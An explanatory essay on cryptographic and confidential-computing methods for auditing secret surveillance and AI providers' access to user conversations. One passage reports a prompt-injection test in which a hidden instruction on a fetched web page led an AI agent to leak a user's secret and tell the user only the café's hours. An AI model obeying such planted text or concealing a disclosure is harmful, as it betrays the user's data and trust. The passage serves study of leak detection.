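A commitment works like a sealed envelope. Suppose a judge signs a secret surveillance order. Her computer adds a long random number to the text and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. She publishes the string. Nobody can work back from it to the order. If she later reveals the order and the random number, anyone can check that they produce the same string. She can't substitute a different order, because finding a second text that produces the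 same string is practically impossible. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing a short secret, such as an email address, by hashing likely addresses until one matches.

An append-only log is a list that people can add to but cannot edit without detection. One common design hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one string, called the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. To show that an entry belongs to a log of a million, the log's keeper needs to supply only about 20 intermediate strings. A dishonest keeper could still show different logs to different people, or show an old version without the latest entries, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive.

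A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a colour-blind man might have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to a friend and asks whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. Someone guessing would get all 20 answers right about once in a million attempts, so 20 right answers convince the man that the colours differ. He still doesn't know which ball is red. Software can prove mathematical statements about committed documents in a similar way.

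Secure multiparty computation lets several people calculate a result from numbers they keep secret from one another. A judge who issued 12 surveillance orders could split that number into 40, −75 and 47, and send one piece to each of three courts. Each court adds up the pieces it receives from all the judges, and the three sums add up to the national total. No court learns how many orders any one judge issued. Real systems pick the pieces at random from a huge range.

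### Proofs about sealed surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) combined these tools to make ordinary criminal surveillance easier to check. When an American judge orders a technology company to give police a user's data, the judge often seals the order and forbids the company to tell the user. Courts forget about many of these orders, so temporary seals become permanent. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had suggested publishing a cover sheet for each sealed order with basic facts such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal.

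In the cryptographic version, the judge posts a commitment to the order on a public log, along with at least the date the seal expires. The police agency then sends its request to the company and posts a commitment to it, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment before it hands over any data. It then posts a commitment to that data and a proof that the order covered all of it. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the original commitment.

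The proposed system would make forgery harder because a forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge. In 2016, authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

The log could also give criminals useful hints. A proof that identified the exact order behind a request might reveal which judge had approved the surveillance and when. An agency can instead prove that its request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders without revealing which one. To produce national statistics, judges split their figures among the 12 regional appeals courts, which calculate the totals together.

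Frankle and colleagues built the main parts and measured their performance:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a match with one known order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Less than 20 seconds |
| Counting how many judges exceeded some number of orders | Tens of minutes for large groups |

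These speeds are easily good enough for a process that already takes hours or days, and for statistics that come out once or twice a year. However, the researchers simulated all the judges on one computer with random data, so they did not test the system with unreliable networks or courts that submit their figures late.

The proofs they tested are also narrower than a proof that the police followed the law. For example, the software shows that the email address in a request is the one the judge approved. A programmer can turn "these two addresses match" into an exact calculation, but nobody can do that for "reasonable, articulable suspicion". At most, an agency could prove that an authorised official had signed a statement of that suspicion.

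Cryptography cannot force people to log what they do. Frankle and colleagues rely partly on the participants watching one another. If an agency sends a company a request with no commitment on the log, the company can tell the judge, and has a reason to, since it might otherwise look complicit. If the agency and the company collude, they can post nothing. The researchers leave that case to trial judges, who should check the log when the evidence reaches court.

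That safeguard would be weak for foreign intelligence, which rarely reaches a court, although the researchers suggest also applying their system to the FISA Court. The NSA's alert list is a good test of the system. Most of the telephone numbers on it had not met the court's standard, so any attempt to prove that they had would have failed. But staff who thought the rule did not apply to incoming call records might never have logged comparisons of those records with the list as searches.

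American courts do not appear to have adopted the system. Judge Smith told MIT CSAIL (2018) that he hoped court administrators would embrace it once the proof of concept became reality. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) still treated such mechanisms as ideas that Congress might one day write into law.

### When the rules are secret too

A year before the work on sealed orders, Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* addressed a harder case, in which the public cannot read the rules an agency must follow. Their design lets the agency prove that a secret record complies with a secret rule without revealing either. The log prevents the agency from backdating anything. The system could run on Ethereum, a public blockchain maintained by many independent computers.

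An agency that uses such a system cannot secretly rewrite a rule after breaking it, and an inspector with the right clearance could later confirm that the rule had not changed. The public learns much less, because an agency whose secret rule allowed it to read everything could still prove perfect compliance. Senator Wyden's complaint about a secret interpretation of Section 702 is that people don't know what the government thinks the law permits, and they could not learn that from a proof of compliance.

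The idea may suit AI providers better than intelligence agencies. A provider can publish its rules on staff access, but has good reason to hide the exact score at which a detector flags a conversation. It could commit to that threshold and prove that it applied the same one to every user.

### Searches that reveal only the overlap

Sometimes investigators need to identify only the people who appear in several sets of records. The FBI caught two bank robbers, the High Country Bandits, by looking for phones that had been near several of their robberies. According to HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?*, that search also covered 149,999 innocent phone users.

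*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) proposed a way to find the robbers without exposing everyone else. Several independent bodies, such as the police and a court, each hold a secret key. Each body adds a layer of encryption to every phone number on every list, so that the same number always becomes the same string. The bodies then look for strings that appear on all the lists and jointly decrypt only those, and the police cannot decrypt the rest alone.

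In a follow-up, *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016), the same researchers reported that their software could compare 150,000 encrypted records within ten minutes. It could also follow a chain of contacts for three hops in under two minutes, producing 27,000 encrypted records. The NSA could in principle have searched telephone records this way and decrypted only the numbers that also appeared on a second list.

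The method protects people who are on only one list, but not an innocent person who is on all of them, such as a driver who delivers to every bank on the robbers' route. An investigator could also submit a made-up list of people he wanted to look up, so the other key holders would have to check where each list came from. With that precaution, two AI providers could compare the email addresses of users they had banned for fraud and learn only which users they had both banned.

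### An access log for an AI provider

Suppose a provider's staff open 50,000 conversations a day, and its rules require someone to approve each access beforehand. An auditor could check this as follows:

1. When an employee opens a conversation, the software records the employee, the account, the time, the reason and the approver's digital signature.
2. At midnight the provider commits to each entry, combines the commitments into a log, and sends the root and the number of entries to the auditor, a regulator and a privacy group.
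3. A month later, the auditor picks 300 entries at random from the 1.5 million the provider has logged.
4. The provider opens each entry by revealing its text, its random number and about 16 intermediate strings. The auditor recalculates the root and compares it with the one the provider sent that night.
5. If an entry is too sensitive to open, for example because it concerns a live police case, the provider instead gives a zero-knowledge proof. It shows that the entry contains a permitted reason and an authorised colleague's signature from before the access.

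As in the earlier sampling example, 300 checks will very probably reveal a problem that affects 1 percent of the entries. If the auditor chooses the entries after receiving the root, and in a way the provider cannot predict, the commitment prevents the provider from repairing its records, such as by adding a missing approval, once it knows which ones the auditor wants. FBI field offices were able to make such repairs before reviews of their surveillance applications.

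The provider could even prove that every entry met the rule. At five seconds per proof, 50,000 proofs would take about 70 hours of computing, so three computers could finish them in a day. The proofs could take longer, because checking a signature takes more calculation than the comparisons that Frankle and colleagues timed.

These proofs don't show that the log is complete. If an engineer reads conversations through a repair tool that, like the FBI's filters, leaves gaps in the record, every proof will still succeed. The problem is worse at an AI provider than in the court system, because the employee, the approver and the keeper of the log all work for the same company, and nobody outside it would notice a missing entry. An outside body could detect missing entries if it held part of the key that decrypts stored conversations, because its server would have to take part in each access and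 would keep its own count.

The proofs also don't show that the stated reason was true. An employee who wants to read a former partner's chats can write that he is following up on a fraud flag, and a busy colleague may sign. The provider could make this harder by recording the flag's number and proving that a detector had flagged the account before he opened it, so he would need a real flag as a pretext.

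An auditor who opens an entry and reads the reason may notice that it makes no sense, whereas a zero-knowledge proof shows only that the reason was on the permitted list. Providers should therefore use such proofs only for the few entries they cannot show her.

Finally, perfect compliance is worth little if the rule is bad. If a rule lets employees read conversations for "service improvement", they can read almost anything they like, and the provider can still prove that they followed the rule.

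### Confidential computing

Confidential computing can partly solve the problem of missing log entries. Some processors can run software in a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot inspect. In a check called remote attestation, the chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has started, and a user can compare this with the expected fingerprint before sending any data. If the only software that can read a conversation also logs each disclosure before making it, an employee cannot read the conversation without creating a log entry.

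Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues built a system of this kind, called CORDE, which they describe in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026). A user's data, including summaries and search terms that a model derives from it, stays inside the protected area by default. Before any of it goes to the provider or another company, CORDE records the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log in a second protected area. The data leaves only after the log confirms the entry. The user's software also checks that it is reading the same log that CORDE writes to, so the provider can't substitute a log that hides some disclosures.

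The researchers tested this by having a user ask an AI agent not to share an invented secret. The user later asked for a café's opening hours, and the web page the agent fetched contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent the secret but told the user only the opening hours. CORDE did not stop the leak, but the user could find it in the log.

In a test where agents often call outside services, CORDE's logging added 0.44 percent to the time each task took. That figure compares CORDE with the same protected system without the log, so it excludes the time added by confidential computing itself. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that protected ordinary processors can be more cost-efficient than protected Nvidia H100 chips, the more usual choice for large models. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), computing directly on encrypted prompts, which requires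 no special hardware, is still impractical for large language models.

Shiina and colleagues have to make several assumptions. Users must trust the chip makers, and must either read the software's code or trust someone who has. The design does not cover attacks that infer secrets from a computer's timing, or control what recipients do with the data they get. A provider could log a disclosure in an encoded form that only it can read, but the researchers assume that it would not, because the suspicious entry would remain for others to examine.

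CORDE lets users see each disclosure of their data, including disclosures to a provider's safety staff, so a user planning an attack could learn that someone had read his conversation. A provider could delay telling users about disclosures to its safety staff but let an outside auditor see them immediately. Innocent users would depend on the auditor during the delay, but they would eventually see what the provider had read.

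### Detecting misuse without reading conversations

OpenAI has begun to use some of these methods for its business customers. In August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing to find misuse spread over many exchanges. Zero data retention had hidden such misuse.

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, describes how OpenAI's system works. When a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the exchange and writes it to the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy, and if the customer controls the encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record. Automated software searches for patterns across related exchanges, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI began introducing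 the system on September 22.

OpenAI still makes its exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Consumer ChatGPT accounts get none of this protection, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic does not charge for its own customer-held storage system, though customers pay their cloud companies to store and transfer the data.

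OpenAI's design protects customers from curious employees but makes false alarms harder to correct. If OpenAI's staff see only a category and a severity, they can't read the conversation to check whether an alarm is false. The customer has to investigate, and can share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal. A bank with a compliance department can handle such an investigation more easily than a small software firm.

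Encrypted storage also doesn't protect a prompt while a model is answering it, because an ordinary server has to hold the text in readable form. In November OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to protect the prompt during that stage. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that only a small group of business customers has it so far. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has not announced a price (*OpenAI测试私密推理功能*, 2026). Apple, Google and Meta already run comparable systems, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

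Customers still need some way to check these promises. Industry analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, quoted in the trade site CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks OpenAI's safety system is entirely feasible and that verifying it is the hard part. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 conference talk.

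Every change to the protected software gives it a new fingerprint, and nobody can rely on that fingerprint until someone trustworthy has read the new code. A provider that adjusts its detectors every week would therefore need a review every week. It could avoid most of these reviews by separating the detectors from a small gatekeeper program that controls what leaves the protected area. Reviewers could examine the gatekeeper once and confirm that it lets out only a category and a severity, however often the detectors change. They would still have to test the detectors for false alarms, because the gatekeeper can limit what an alert reveals about a user but can't check whether the alert is right.
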